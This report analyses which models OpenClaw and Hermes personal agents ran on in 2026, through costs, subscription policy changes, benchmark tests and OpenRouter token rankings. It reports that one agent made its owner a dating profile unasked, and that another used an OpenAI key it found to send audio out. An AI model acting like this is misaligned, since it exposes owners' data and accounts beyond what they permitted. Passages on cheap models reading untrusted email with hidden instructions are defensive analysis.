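Even an agent that acts alone has usually been given some instruction. Jack Luo, a computer science student, told his OpenClaw agent to explore what it could do and to join platforms for agents such as Moltbook. He later found that, without being asked, it had made him a profile on MoltMatch, a dating site for agents acting on people's behalf, and was screening matches.

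The timing of posts is a better clue to human involvement than their text. An agent that posts only when its heartbeat wakes it should leave fairly regular gaps between posts, while an owner who keeps stepping in makes the gaps irregular. Irregular gaps are a sign of human involvement, but regular gaps are weaker evidence of independence, because a simple script can also post on a schedule and because the heartbeat shows only when the agent woke, not what its owner had told it to say.

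Li and colleagues cite research suggesting that agents on Moltbook exchanged tutorials, working knowledge and norms of behaviour. Researchers can use the posts to establish what the accounts wrote to each other and how ideas spread among them, but they can't tell from the posts alone which model wrote a tutorial or whether the agent's owner had asked for one.

Much of the missing evidence is on the owners' machines. Gruber and Hilgert found that OpenClaw keeps its settings, including the chosen model, in a hidden folder, along with older copies of the settings and full transcripts of conversations and tool calls. OpenClaw also logs each run of a scheduled job. An investigator with that folder could often work out which model an agent was using and whether a person had prompted it, but a reader of Moltbook sees only the post.

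## Price and access push users toward other models, spring 2026

OpenClaw's developers told users to run their agents on Claude Opus, but an agent that works around the clock on Opus is expensive. Over the winter many owners kept costs down by connecting a flat-rate Claude plan. Anthropic restricted this between January and April 2026, and those owners then had to pay by the token, move to another company's plan or choose a cheaper model.

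### What a heartbeat costs

The harness sends its standing instructions with every request. Rasmus Lerdorf, the creator of PHP, tested models in his own OpenClaw set-up and put these instructions at about 19,000 tokens in February (*OpenClaw Model Research*, 2026). The model had to read them all before answering even a question about the capital of Denmark.

Heartbeats, the agent's timed wake-ups, repeat this cost all day. OpenClaw sent one every 30 minutes by default, or every hour if the owner had signed in with a Claude plan. Half-hourly heartbeats come to 1,440 in a 30-day month. They could also include the agent's past conversation. In a code change of 14 March, *Add isolatedSession option for fresh session per heartbeat run* (2026), Zhang wrote that such a heartbeat used about 100,000 tokens. His option starts each heartbeat in a fresh session, which he said reduces it to 2,000–5,000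 tokens. That is less than Lerdorf's standing instructions alone, so Zhang was probably leaving those out or assuming a trimmed version.

The example below assumes that each heartbeat is one request with a 200-token reply. The Claude prices are those of November 2026, from OpenClaw's *Anthropic*, the project's guide to using Claude. For Opus 5.5 and a 19,000-token prompt, the monthly sum is:

- prompts: 1,440 × 19,000 = 27.36 million tokens, at $4 per million = $109.44
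- replies: 1,440 × 200 = 288,000 tokens, at $20 per million = $5.76
- total without caching: $115.20
- total if the provider has the prompt in its cache, at $0.20 per million: $5.47 + $5.76 = $11.23

| Monthly cost of half-hourly heartbeats | Kind | 19,000 tokens, uncached | 19,000 tokens, cached | 100,000 tokens, uncached | 100,000 tokens, cached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | $115 | $11 | $582 | $35 |
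| Claude Haiku 5.5 | closed, small-tier | $2.88 | $0.42 | $14.54 | $1.58 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | open-weight | $4.28 | $0.26 | $21.77 | $0.60 |

DeepSeek's figures use its off-peak prices. Haiku's cached figures assume that a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price, the ratio given in Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions*. Haiku's price rises to five times the normal rate once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, so a slightly longer conversation would raise its uncached cost from $14.54 to about $73. Real heartbeats cost more than the table shows, because an agent that opens a mailbox sends the whole prompt again after each tool call.

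The cached columns apply only if the cache still exists when the next heartbeat arrives. Anthropic's ordinary cache lasts five minutes, and storing text in it costs $5 per million tokens for Opus 5.5. With a heartbeat every half hour, the cache would expire and need refilling each time, which would cost about $143 a month, more than not caching at all. A one-hour cache solves this. OpenClaw's *Technical reference* gives an example that pairs one with a heartbeat every 55 minutes, so the cache never expires. That would cost about $6 a month on Opus 5.5, while a heartbeat only every two hours without caching would cost about $29.

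By Lerdorf's price list, the uncached 19,000-token example would have cost about $29 a month in February on Claude Haiku 4.5 and $13 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. The same heartbeats would have cost under $6 on Grok 4.1 Fast, a closed model from xAI, so an owner could cut the bill without switching to open weights. By November, Anthropic's small model was cheaper than DeepSeek's unless the cache was warm, so open weights saved less in autumn than in spring, at least for owners comparing these models.

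### Anthropic and Google restrict their plans

Flat-rate plans hid these differences because subscribers paid the same whichever model their agents used, up to the plan's limits. In early 2026, a $20 Claude plan could cover agent use that would have cost hundreds of dollars through the API, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026).

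In January Anthropic began to block outside harnesses that used Claude plans by posing as Claude Code. Thariq, who works on the Claude Code team, said the practice broke the company's terms and produced unusual traffic that made problems hard to diagnose, according to PiunikaWeb's *Anthropic reportedly blocking non-official Claude API connections* (2026). He said that developers should use the API and that Anthropic had lifted the bans imposed over the issue. OpenCode, a coding harness, quickly released a version that accepted ChatGPT plans.

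Some OpenClaw owners made the same move in February. *OpenAI makes OpenClaw inexpensive* (Warner, 2026), published on the 20th, gave a short command for connecting a ChatGPT plan. Warner learned it from a consultant who kept setting it up for clients "because of Claude's ban". Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, had joined OpenAI a few days earlier. In a post quoted in mjtsai's *OpenClaw Developer Joins OpenAI* (2026), he wrote that he needed access to the latest models and research to build an agent his mother could use, and that OpenClaw would stay open source. The software still accepted every company's models, but OpenAI now supported its foundation.

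Later that month Google cut off people who had used its coding tool, Antigravity, to connect OpenClaw to Gemini. Varun Mohan, an engineer at Google DeepMind, said "malicious usage" had degraded the service, according to VentureBeat's *Google clamps down on Antigravity malicious usage, cutting off OpenClaw users*. Steinberger called the bans "draconian" and said he would probably remove support for Antigravity, Business Today's *Google restricts Antigravity users tied to suspicious OpenClaw behaviour* (2026) reports. The forum post *Can Google AI Ultra be used with OpenClaw via OAuth?*, by a subscriber to Google's AI plan, asked for an official way to connect the two and pointed out that plans from OpenAI, Alibaba Cloud and MiniMax already worked. So Gemini became harder to use than several Chinese models for OpenClaw owners who wanted a flat price.

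Anthropic imposed its broadest restriction in April. On Friday the 3rd, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced that Claude plans would stop covering outside tools such as OpenClaw at noon Pacific time the next day. Users could still run Claude in those tools with an API key or with "extra usage" billed on top of the plan, according to his post, which ForkLog's *Anthropic Restricts OpenClaw Usage in Claude Amidst Feature Copying Allegations* (2026) quotes. The company's email to customers, reproduced in a Hacker News thread titled *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*, said enforcement would start with OpenClaw and extend to other harnesses shortly. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026) notes that Anthropic offered a one-time credit equal to a month's subscription and discounts of up to 30% on prepaid usage.

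Anthropic gave limited capacity as its reason, writing in the email that these tools put "an outsized strain on our systems". Cherny also said that outside harnesses often made poor use of the cache, so Anthropic's computers had to process the same text repeatedly. The heartbeat example partly supports him, since at list prices an Opus agent with no cache costs ten times as much as one with a warm cache. But harness developers could fix part of this problem, and OpenClaw's developers were already working on heartbeat costs in March.

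The Next Web (2026) reported that costs could rise to 50 times what users had paid. Someone on a $20 plan would then pay $1,000 a month, so the figure can only describe very heavy users. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reported that some users were looking into running models on their own machines to escape the limits, but did not say how many switched.

### ChatGPT plans become an official route

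Some users had trouble moving their agents to ChatGPT. *How to Survive OpenClaw on Codex*, by telegraphic, describes switching an agent named Jean to OpenAI's Codex model in mid-March and calls the next three weeks "extremely challenging". When Lerdorf connected GPT-5.3-codex through a ChatGPT plan in February, it made no tool calls and invented its data. The same model worked through OpenRouter. He concluded that the plan did not support agents, but a fault in the connection is more likely, because Warner was promoting the same route that month.

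OpenAI publicly endorsed the route at the start of May, when Altman invited ChatGPT subscribers to sign in to OpenClaw. The Next Web's *OpenAI just turned ChatGPT into the backend* (2026) priced a set-up at $23 a month: $20 for a ChatGPT Plus plan, which gave the agent GPT-5.4, and $3 for a service that hosts OpenClaw. According to the article, this was steering OpenClaw's three million users towards ChatGPT as their default model. It doesn't report how many switched, and plan users had been able to connect since at least February, so the announcement's effect is uncertain.

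OpenClaw's developers also changed how the software ran OpenAI's models. *OpenAI Models in OpenClaw, Done Right*, a post from May, presented signing in with a ChatGPT account as the normal way to use them, with GPT-5.5 as its example. OpenClaw had previously run the agent loop for these models itself. It now passed each turn to Codex, which ran the model and its tool calls, but still managed the chat channels, memory and scheduled jobs.

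This arrangement also made prompts smaller. Codex could search for a tool and load its description when needed, so OpenClaw no longer had to put every description in the first prompt. The developers were testing a similar method for other companies' models but had not turned it on by default. So for a while, an owner who chose OpenAI got a low fixed price and the best-supported version of the software.

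### How Claude plans came back

OpenClaw could use a Claude plan in two ways, which were treated differently in the April dispute. It could contact Anthropic's servers itself with the owner's Claude login, or it could start Claude Code on the owner's machine and have Claude Code contact them. For the second method it used `claude -p`, a command that runs Claude Code without a person at the keyboard.

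Within days of the April change, Cherny said publicly that use through the command-line tool was allowed, and OpenClaw's developers relied on that statement. But Steinberger wrote on Hacker News that month that Anthropic was still blocking parts of OpenClaw's prompt, which left the route in a "weird limbo". To save tokens, he had also made OpenClaw turn off heartbeats, which let the agent start work on its own, by default when it used Claude Code. Owners who stayed on a Claude plan this way kept a strong model but lost heartbeats unless they changed the setting.

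On 21 April, jmsflknr (2026) shared OpenClaw's documentation on Hacker News under the title *Anthropic says OpenClaw-style Claude CLI usage is allowed again*. One commenter argued that Anthropic had never banned this use of the CLI, but others said Anthropic had detected and blocked OpenClaw's prompts there. One reported an email threatening a ban. Several complained that the news came from OpenClaw, not Anthropic.

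Anthropic changed course again in May, announcing that from 15 June outside harnesses and `claude -p` would draw on a separate monthly credit of $20 to $200, depending on the plan. Anthropic would charge this use at API prices, and unused credit would expire each month. At the November price of Opus 5.5, a $20 credit would cover about five days of uncached half-hourly heartbeats, or nearly two months of cached ones. Theo Browne, who makes videos about programming, said in a post quoted by VentureBeat that the change cut usage by a factor of 25 for people who relied on outside tools. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that OpenAI was offering new business customers two free months of Codex at the same time.

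The credit never took effect, because Anthropic paused the change on 15 June, the day it was due to start, so this use stayed on ordinary plan limits. Under a notice of 7 October, Max, Ultra and Team subscribers also got monthly API credits, but the treatment of plan logins did not change.

In the autumn, OpenClaw's documentation described Claude plans as usable through the command-line tool, and the owner's usage was no longer metered separately. Anthropic still banned outside developers from routing requests through plan logins, but its terms let a person sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code with their own plan. Under the same terms, the advertised limits assume "ordinary, individual usage", and an agent that runs all day might not qualify. OpenClaw's November guide also describes an older method in which OpenClaw sends requests itself with a saved login token and gives a Claude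 Code version number. That method is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's terms.

These changes let hobbyists on a flat plan use a strong closed model again. By November, new OpenClaw installations connected to Claude defaulted to Opus 5.5, whether they used an API key or Claude Code.

### Open-weight models as a replacement

On 27 March, a week before Anthropic's April restriction, Hugging Face published "Liberate your OpenClaw", an appeal to owners whose plans no longer worked. The company hosts open-weight models and sells access to them, so it stood to gain if they switched. It chose GLM-5 as the hosted option because of its scores on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and offered the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 to owners who wanted to run a model at home. Owners could paste a link to the page into a coding agent and ask it to make the change.

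Hugging Face did not report any tests of these models inside OpenClaw. Lerdorf had run such tests a month earlier, with four requests of the kind he might send his own assistant:

1. Is flank steak on sale at any local grocery store?
2. When is the next rocket launch?
3. What is the weather in Jupiter, Florida?
4. What is the capital of Denmark?

For the first three, the model had to find the right skill, run its script and report the result. The fourth needed no tools. He marked each answer as a pass, a partial pass or a failure. The table shows 10 of the 16 hosted models he scored.

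| Model, February 2026 | Kind | Passes, of 4 | Partial passes | Failures | Cost of all four | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 4 | 0 | 0 | $0.176 | 9.3 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 4 | 0 | 0 | $0.250 | 35.3 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | closed, small-tier | 4 | 0 | 0 | $0.052 | 19.8 s |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | closed, small-tier | 4 | 0 | 0 | $0.020 | 19.5 s |
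| GLM-4.6 | open-weight | 4 | 0 | 0 | $0.043 | 29.7 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | open-weight | 3 | 1 | 0 | $0.041 | 23.3 s |
| GPT-oss-120b | open-weight | 3 | 0 | 1 | $0.006 | 12.8 s |
| GPT-oss-20b | open-weight | 2 | 1 | 1 | $0.003 | 7.0 s |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | closed, small-tier | 1 | 3 | 0 | $0.058 | 8.2 s |
| Devstral Small | open-weight | 1 | 1 | 2 | $0.093 | 40.9 s |

The scores partly reflect Lerdorf's taste. Haiku answered everything correctly with the right tools but lost marks for sending extra messages such as "Let me check…", while GLM-4.6 got full marks even though it listed a beefsteak tomato among the steak deals. Other models had more serious failures. GPT-oss-120b ran the grocery script but never replied. Devstral Small started 41 helper agents to look for flank steak and used 922,000 tokens over the four requests. Devstral's input tokens cost half as much as Grok's, but its whole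 test cost more than four times as much.

Lerdorf also tried three models on his own hardware, and none was usable. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 searched the web when it should have used the skills. GLM-4.7-Flash chose the wrong tools and made up information. The 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 did not fit on his 24-gigabyte graphics card together with OpenClaw's long prompt. Hugging Face later recommended a model of that size, but specified 32 gigabytes of memory.

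Lerdorf concluded that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could not handle OpenClaw's instructions. That is a little too strong, because GPT-oss-20b, with 21 billion, handled the rocket request without a mistake when running on a rented server. His test was also small, with four easy requests and one set of skills. It included no long jobs or hostile text, and he did not test Opus. The test does show that some hosted open-weight models could do an assistant's everyday lookups in February, while the ones he could run at home could not.

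Hacker News users disagreed about hosted models too. In the April thread, one called MiniMax 2.7 "pretty decent" at $0.30 per million input tokens, while another found it too far behind Claude Sonnet to use. A third said that hosting an open model cost far more than subscribing to a better closed one. As long as companies sold plans below API prices, an agent's owner could save money by switching from one closed model to another. Lerdorf chose two closed models for his agent.

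### Agents with more than one model

Lerdorf's software sorted requests by difficulty. It sent light and medium requests to Grok 4.1 Fast and heavy ones to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had cost nine times as much in his test. He thought Sonnet was worth the price only for complex jobs with many steps.

digitalknk (2026), in *Running OpenClaw Without Burning Money, Quotas, or Your Sanity*, describes a set-up that had held up for its author over months of use. The default model was GLM-5.1, from the open-weight GLM family, with GLM-5 Turbo as a fallback. Heartbeats ran on a cheap model. Stronger models handled particular jobs, such as designing agents or repairing something broken, and only when asked. The author had earlier left a strong model running all day, hit the provider's limits and had to wait for them to reset. Letting software choose the model had not worked either, because it caused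 sudden costs and behaviour that was hard to explain.

This cost about $45 to $50 a month, of which $5 to $10 was for API use and the rest for coding subscriptions. The author advised against buying hardware for OpenClaw early on and priced a Mac Studio that could hold large models at more than $9,000. At $50 a month, that machine would take 15 years to pay for itself, even if it replaced every subscription and used no electricity.

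The author also took security precautions, keeping the agent's control page closed to the internet, requiring that third-party skills be read and rebuilt before use, and advising new owners to watch an agent for several days before letting it run unattended. This single case is weak evidence against the idea that careful users stay with the strongest models and reckless users run open-weight ones.

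OpenClaw mixes models by default. In November a new Claude set-up used Opus 5.5 as its main model and Haiku 5.5 as a "utility model", a second, cheaper model in the same agent. Owners could add others for heartbeats, helper agents and fallbacks.

The question "which model does this agent run on?" can then have several correct answers. Suppose an agent sends 48 heartbeats a day to Grok 4.1 Fast, each with a 19,000-token prompt, and does one research job on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that takes ten requests of 25,000 tokens. At February's prices, leaving out replies and caching, the day looks like this:

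| Measure | Grok 4.1 Fast | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | 48 (83%) | 10 (17%) |
| Input tokens | 912,000 (78%) | 250,000 (22%) |
| Cost of input | $0.18 (20%) | $0.75 (80%) |

This agent would count as mostly Grok if measured by tokens on a router, and mostly Claude if measured by spending. In a survey, the owner would probably name Claude, which does the work they notice. None of these measures shows which model sent an email or deleted a file.

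For security, the model that reads incoming text matters more than the one that does most of the work. Owners often use heartbeats to check their inboxes, and digitalknk's guide recommends running those checks on a cheap model that passes anything difficult to a stronger one. The guide also recommends stronger models for work with tools, and OpenClaw's developers warn against using weak models to read untrusted text. If an owner follows only the cost advice, the cheap model reads a stranger's email first and determines whether it reaches the stronger model. Giving the heartbeat read-only tools would limit the damage, but the owner has to set that up separately from choosing the model.

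## What personal agents run on in late 2026

The best public count of the models behind personal agents comes from OpenRouter, which publishes a ranking for each app that agrees to usage tracking. On 4 December 2026, its page on OpenClaw showed 10.5 trillion tokens over the previous 30 days across 504 models, with ten models handling about 8.5 trillion. No Claude model was among the ten, although OpenClaw's developers had told everyone in January to use Claude Opus. The only clearly closed model in the top ten was OpenAI's small-tier GPT-6 Luna, with about 1.5% of the group's tokens.

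The table adds figures from a copy of the same page on OpenClaw dated 15 November.

| Model | Tokens to 15 November | Tokens to 4 December | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step 5 Preview | 6.29 trillion | 3.03 trillion | uncertain |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 1017 version | 1.18 trillion | 1.54 trillion | open |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 1.23 trillion | 1.41 trillion | uncertain |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 981 billion | 965 billion | open |
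| GLM 5.3 Flash | 666 billion | 523 billion | open |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 305 billion | 347 billion | probably open |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, 0731 version | 288 billion | 216 billion | open |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, 0423 version | 211 billion | 187 billion | open |
| GLM 5.3 | 228 billion | 164 billion | probably open |
| GPT-6 Luna | outside the top ten | 125 billion | closed |
| All models | 13.6 trillion | 10.5 trillion | |

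OpenRouter's ranking doesn't show which models people can download. Nvidia published the weights of Nemotron 3 Super, so Nemotron 3 Ultra is probably open too. StepFun, the Chinese company behind Step 5 Preview, described its earlier Step 3.5 Flash as open-source, but developers sometimes offer a preview before they release the weights. The open and probably open models in the table account for 3.9 trillion tokens, or 38% of OpenClaw's traffic through OpenRouter. If Step 5 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash are also open, the share is 80%.

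The ranking doesn't list prices either, so it is hard to tell which of the ten models were free. Step 5 Preview probably was. Its traffic fell by 3.3 trillion tokens in under three weeks, while OpenClaw's total fell by 3.1 trillion. The rest of OpenClaw's traffic rose slightly, from 7.3 to 7.5 trillion. A free trial that ended in November would produce this pattern.

But a free trial should have attracted users of other harnesses too. According to OpenRouter's *Hermes Agent*, Step 5 Preview accounted for only 5% of the tokens used by Hermes Agent, a rival harness, in the month to 18 November, compared with 46% of OpenClaw's three days earlier. A few very heavy OpenClaw users, or a hosting service that had made Step 5 Preview its default, would explain the difference better.

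### How the ranking changed during the year

Chinese models were already ahead on OpenRouter in early 2026. AIGazine reported that in one week they handled 5.3 trillion of the 8.7 trillion tokens processed by the ten most-used models. MiniMax M2.5 led with 2.45 trillion. These figures cover all OpenRouter use, including role-play and coding, so they are only a rough guide to what personal agents run on.

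Claude was still prominent among OpenClaw users in the spring. A copy of the May edition of OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* (2026) lists 20 models with a combined 7.85 trillion tokens. GLM 5 Turbo ranked first with 885 billion, followed by MiniMax M2.7 with 859 billion and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 827 billion. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked fifth.

The last column below estimates spending on each model by multiplying its tokens by its input price in the May list. The estimate does not account for the higher price of output tokens or the discounts for cached input.

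| Models in the May top 20 | Tokens | Share of tokens | Share of cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude (4 models) | 1.81 trillion | 23% | 76% |
| Free, or with no listed price (4) | 1.60 trillion | 20% | 0% |
| Google's Gemini (3) | 0.95 trillion | 12% | 3% |
| All others (9) | 3.50 trillion | 45% | 21% |

CodeSOTA's *Which models do AI agents actually use?* found a similar gap in April across 30 apps on OpenRouter, where Anthropic's models had 17% of the tokens and 62% of the estimated spending. Its dollar totals are probably too high. The figures for Opus, Sonnet and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro each imply that output made up 28% of tokens, so CodeSOTA seems to have assumed the same mix of input and output for every model. Output is a far smaller share of tokens for an agent that resends its whole history at each step. The spending shares are more trustworthy than the totals, since the same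 error affects every company.

Elephant Alpha, one of the four models without a price, came with a notice that its provider might log prompts and use them for training. Those prompts could include an owner's email if they had connected an inbox to it.

OpenClaw's traffic then declined over the summer. A copy of the page on OpenClaw from 23 May shows 6.95 trillion tokens in 30 days, and by 2 September the page showed 4.65 trillion. By mid-November the total had almost tripled, and Step 5 Preview accounted for about 70% of the increase.

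By December Claude had dropped out of the top ten, but OpenClaw users may still have been using it. About 2 trillion tokens went to models outside the top ten, each of which had less than GPT-6 Luna's 125 billion. If users had spread their Claude traffic over eight models, the number CodeSOTA counted in April, Claude could have received just under a trillion tokens, or 9.5% of the total, without any Claude model making the list. That is an upper limit, and the real figure is probably much lower.

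The decline may have happened because owners moved to cheaper models, or because they kept Claude but stopped paying for it through OpenRouter. The May list covers the weeks after Anthropic's April restriction, when some Claude users had to pay by the token. By autumn they could use Claude through their plans again, which doesn't appear in OpenRouter's data.

OpenAI's models are a test of the second explanation. The only OpenAI model in the May top 20 was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model available for free. No GPT-5 model appeared, although owners were already running GPT-5 models in OpenClaw through ChatGPT plans. A model's absence from the ranking is therefore poor evidence that few agents use it.

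### Hermes Agent overtakes OpenClaw

Nous Research launched Hermes Agent in February 2026. It runs continuously, remembers earlier sessions, and writes reusable skills from its own experience. In May, *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw* reported that Hermes had passed OpenClaw in daily tokens on OpenRouter. Captain Jack Smith reported in *Hermes Agent Leads Global Token Use. What Does That Actually Mean?* that Hermes used 629 billion tokens on May 26 and OpenClaw used 154 billion. In late November, the daily figures on OpenRouter were 1.75 trillion for Hermes and 488 billion for OpenClaw.

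Token counts overstate Hermes' lead if it uses more tokens for the same work, as some users have complained. Still, a hobbyist's agent on OpenRouter is now probably more likely to run in Hermes than in OpenClaw. The shift to Hermes has not brought a return to closed models.

In May, SuanNi's *Hermes Agent Overtakes OpenClaw to Lead Global Token Consumption* listed Hermes' five leading models as MiMo-V2-Pro, MiniMax M2.7, Nemotron 3 Super, Step 3.5 Flash and a preview of Tencent's Hy3. By 18 November, OpenRouter had counted 56.8 trillion tokens over the month, and three versions of DeepSeek's Flash models had 41% of the traffic. Solar Mini 4, from the Korean company Upstage, was third. None of Nous Research's own models made the top ten.

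Claude Opus 5.5 ranked tenth in Hermes, with 1.32 trillion tokens, or 2.3% of the total. At the list price of $4 per million input tokens, those would cost about $5.3 million. The 21.9 trillion tokens of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would cost about $3.3 million at DeepSeek's own off-peak price. Discounts for cached text would reduce both bills, and DeepSeek's by more. So some Hermes users were willing to pay by the token for one of the strongest models, and they probably spent more in total than users of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did.

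### What token counts miss

OpenRouter's *Top AI Models Used by OpenClaw* carries a warning that its figures cover only OpenRouter and measure adoption, not quality. They leave out three kinds of use:

- **ChatGPT and Claude plans.** These run strong closed models, so leaving them out makes agents look weaker than they are.
- **Accounts with a model's own developer.** Someone with an Anthropic or DeepSeek key has no need of a router. The effect could go either way.
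- **Models on the owner's computer.** These are mostly small open-weight models, so leaving them out makes agents look stronger than they are.

OpenRouter probably handles traffic from only a minority of the agents, though this rests on a rough calculation. An agent that does nothing but run half-hourly heartbeats uses about 27 million tokens a month, so 10.5 trillion tokens would supply about 380,000 of them. The Next Web put OpenClaw's users at three million in May. The comparison is loose because many of those users may have stopped using it, and an agent with its heartbeats turned off can use far fewer tokens.

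OpenRouter's data sometimes covers only part of one person's use. In Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead — Long Live OpenClaw*, an analyst describes using OpenRouter to switch a personal assistant from Claude to Kimi K2.5, which cut its cost about twentyfold. The analyst kept a Claude Max plan for serious coding, but OpenRouter would record this person as a Kimi user.

That case fits the claim being tested fairly well, since the analyst moved the assistant to the cheaper model and kept the stronger one for work they presumably watched more closely. Other owners could easily do the opposite, and the token counts would look the same.

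An invented example shows how poorly token counts can track risk. Suppose ten people run agents for a month. Eight use DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, mostly for heartbeats and news summaries. Each of their agents uses 100 million tokens and takes five consequential actions, such as sending an email, without asking. The other two people use Claude Opus 5.5 to handle their mail and pay their bills. Each of their agents uses 20 million tokens and takes 80 consequential actions without asking.

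| | Eight DeepSeek agents | Two Opus agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | 800 million (95%) | 40 million (5%) |
| Agents | 80% | 20% |
| Unapproved consequential actions | 40 (20%) | 160 (80%) |

By tokens, the group would appear to run almost entirely on an open-weight model, even though a frontier model took four fifths of the actions that could hurt somebody. If the two Opus owners turned on approvals, the token counts would stay the same, but every unapproved action would come from DeepSeek. The December ranking is compatible with either situation. It shows that open-weight models process a great deal of text for OpenClaw users, which somewhat supports the premise that hobbyists mostly run them, but it can't show which models the boldest users trust with their accounts.

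### OpenClaw 2.0 looks for a subscription first

OpenClaw's developers released version 2.0 at the end of August, after nearly seven weeks without an update. It contained more than 16,000 code contributions, roughly half of what the project had ever accepted. First-time users no longer begin setup by choosing a model and pasting in a key, because the software checks what is already on their computer, including ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, API keys and local models.

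Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* describes the process. The set-up program scans for:

1. verified sign-ins to Codex, ChatGPT or Claude's command-line tool
2. an API key, or a sign-in with another model provider
3. suitable models in Ollama or LM Studio, two programs for running models at home

It then sends a test request to the chosen model and saves the choice only if the model responds. A later release, OpenClaw's *v2026.9.1* (2026), shortened this further with a recommended "Quick Start" that can reuse Claude Code or Codex access, or an existing key, and open the agent's dashboard after a single choice.

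The model a new owner gets therefore depends largely on what they already pay for. GMagazine, in a repost of an article from the news site MarkTechPost, reported that new OpenAI set-ups default to GPT-5.6. OpenClaw's *Getting started* confirms this and specifies that they use Sol, the top of the model's three tiers (Sol, Terra and Luna), whether the owner signs in with a ChatGPT plan or enters an API key. In the spring, according to OpenClaw, connecting a ChatGPT plan set GPT-5.5 as the default for owners who hadn't chosen a model.

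People who connect a cheaper provider get a weaker default model. In April, OpenClaw (2026) made DeepSeek V4 Flash the starting model for people who set up with DeepSeek, according to its release notes.

Not everyone uses these defaults. Updating OpenClaw doesn't change a model that the owner explicitly chose, so someone who picked GPT-5.5 in May could still have been using it in December. Older models also remained in use in the OpenRouter ranking. The 0423 version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose number appears to be its April date, handled 187 billion tokens in the month to 4 December, although DeepSeek had released at least three newer versions by then.

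The new set-up matters most to the claim under test when users are careless. A person who accepts every suggestion, reads none of the security advice and already has a ChatGPT plan ends up with a strong closed model, because that takes the least effort. An equally careless person without a plan might end up with a free model or a small one running at home. OpenClaw's developers don't publish how many installations use each kind of model, but the defaults now weaken the claim for people who already subscribe to an AI service.

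An agent can also use a model that its owner did not choose. Steinberger has described sending his prototype a voice message from Marrakech, as the Chinese technology outlet ifanr recounts in its August article on OpenClaw. The file had no extension, and he had not set the agent up to handle audio. The agent identified the file type, found that the speech-recognition program Whisper was not installed, and used an OpenAI key it found on the machine to send the recording to OpenAI's server for transcription. Steinberger took this as a sign of how well models trained for coding could solve other problems. So an agent's settings file may not list every model that handles its owner's data.

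### Models on home hardware

Home use leaves no public count, but both OpenClaw's developers and hardware companies made it easier during 2026. TechSpot reported in August that AMD and Nvidia had each published a guide to running OpenClaw on their own hardware. NVIDIA recommends these models:

| Hardware | Recommended model | Parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DGX Spark, a small desktop computer for AI work | Qwen3.6 35B | 35 billion |
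| Graphics card with 24 GB of memory or more | Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion |
| Graphics card with 12 to 16 GB | Qwen 3.5 9B or Gemma 4 12B | 9 or 12 billion |
| Graphics card with 6 to 8 GB | Qwen 3.5 4B | 4 billion |

Nvidia sells all of this hardware, so it has an interest in making the list long. Only the first row meets the 30-billion-parameter minimum that Lerdorf set in February, though the newer Qwen models may well be better than those he tried. Context space is also a problem. Nvidia advises a window of at least 32,000 tokens, and OpenClaw's standing instructions alone could fill more than half of that.

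OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026) responded to such limits with changes to its set-up program, which now checks the computer's memory, graphics hardware and disk space, then recommends a model that should fit. The smallest option needs 8 GB of memory. The program also gives the model a shorter list of tools, so it has less text to process. Before making the model the default, the program requires it to answer a message and read a real file with a tool. Without a graphics card, a reply can still take several minutes.

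The file test screens out models that can't produce a valid command, like Vicuna in 2023. It doesn't measure whether a model that passes would follow instructions hidden in the file. The shorter tool list might remove some dangerous tools, but the developers present it as a way to reduce how much text the model has to read.

Slow replies and short context windows probably keep most home models out of demanding work. But an overnight job that sorts email doesn't need a fast reply, so a slow local model is bearable for some of the least supervised uses. The number of people who run such jobs at home is unknown.

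### Chinese companies' own versions

In China, many people came to OpenClaw through a company's repackaged version. By April, at least 14 leading internet companies, model developers and hardware makers had launched such versions, according to ifanr. The total was more than 20 when companies selling hosting, security tools or skills were included. OpenClaw itself required a command line, an API key and a computer that stayed on. The Chinese products replaced this with a graphical set-up that took a few minutes, and some also included a cloud computer, backups and a connection to local chat apps.

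ifanr does not name the models behind these products. Most of the companies make models of their own, however, and several of those appear in the OpenRouter rankings for OpenClaw or Hermes.

| Product | Company | The company's models in those rankings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QClaw | Tencent | Hy3 preview |
| ArkClaw | ByteDance | none |
| AutoClaw | Zhipu, also called Z.ai | GLM 5 Turbo, GLM 5.3, GLM 5.3 Flash |
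| CoPaw | Alibaba | Qwen3.6 Plus |
| Kimi Claw | Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 |
| MaxClaw | MiniMax | M2.5, M2.7, M3, M3.1 Flash |
| MiClaw | Xiaomi | MiMo-V2-Pro, MiMo-V2-Flash |

A company that sells both an agent and a model has a reason to make its own model the default, so these products probably run mainly on Chinese models. Some of those models are open-weight, but a customer of a hosted product has no more control over the model than a ChatGPT subscriber has over GPT-5.6.

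OpenRouter's rankings probably leave out most of the traffic from these products, because a company that runs its own model on its own servers doesn't need a router. Leaving out Chinese products makes the rankings understate the use of Chinese models. The rankings also understate the use of strong closed models, because they leave out ChatGPT and Claude plans. Nobody has published figures showing which gap is larger.

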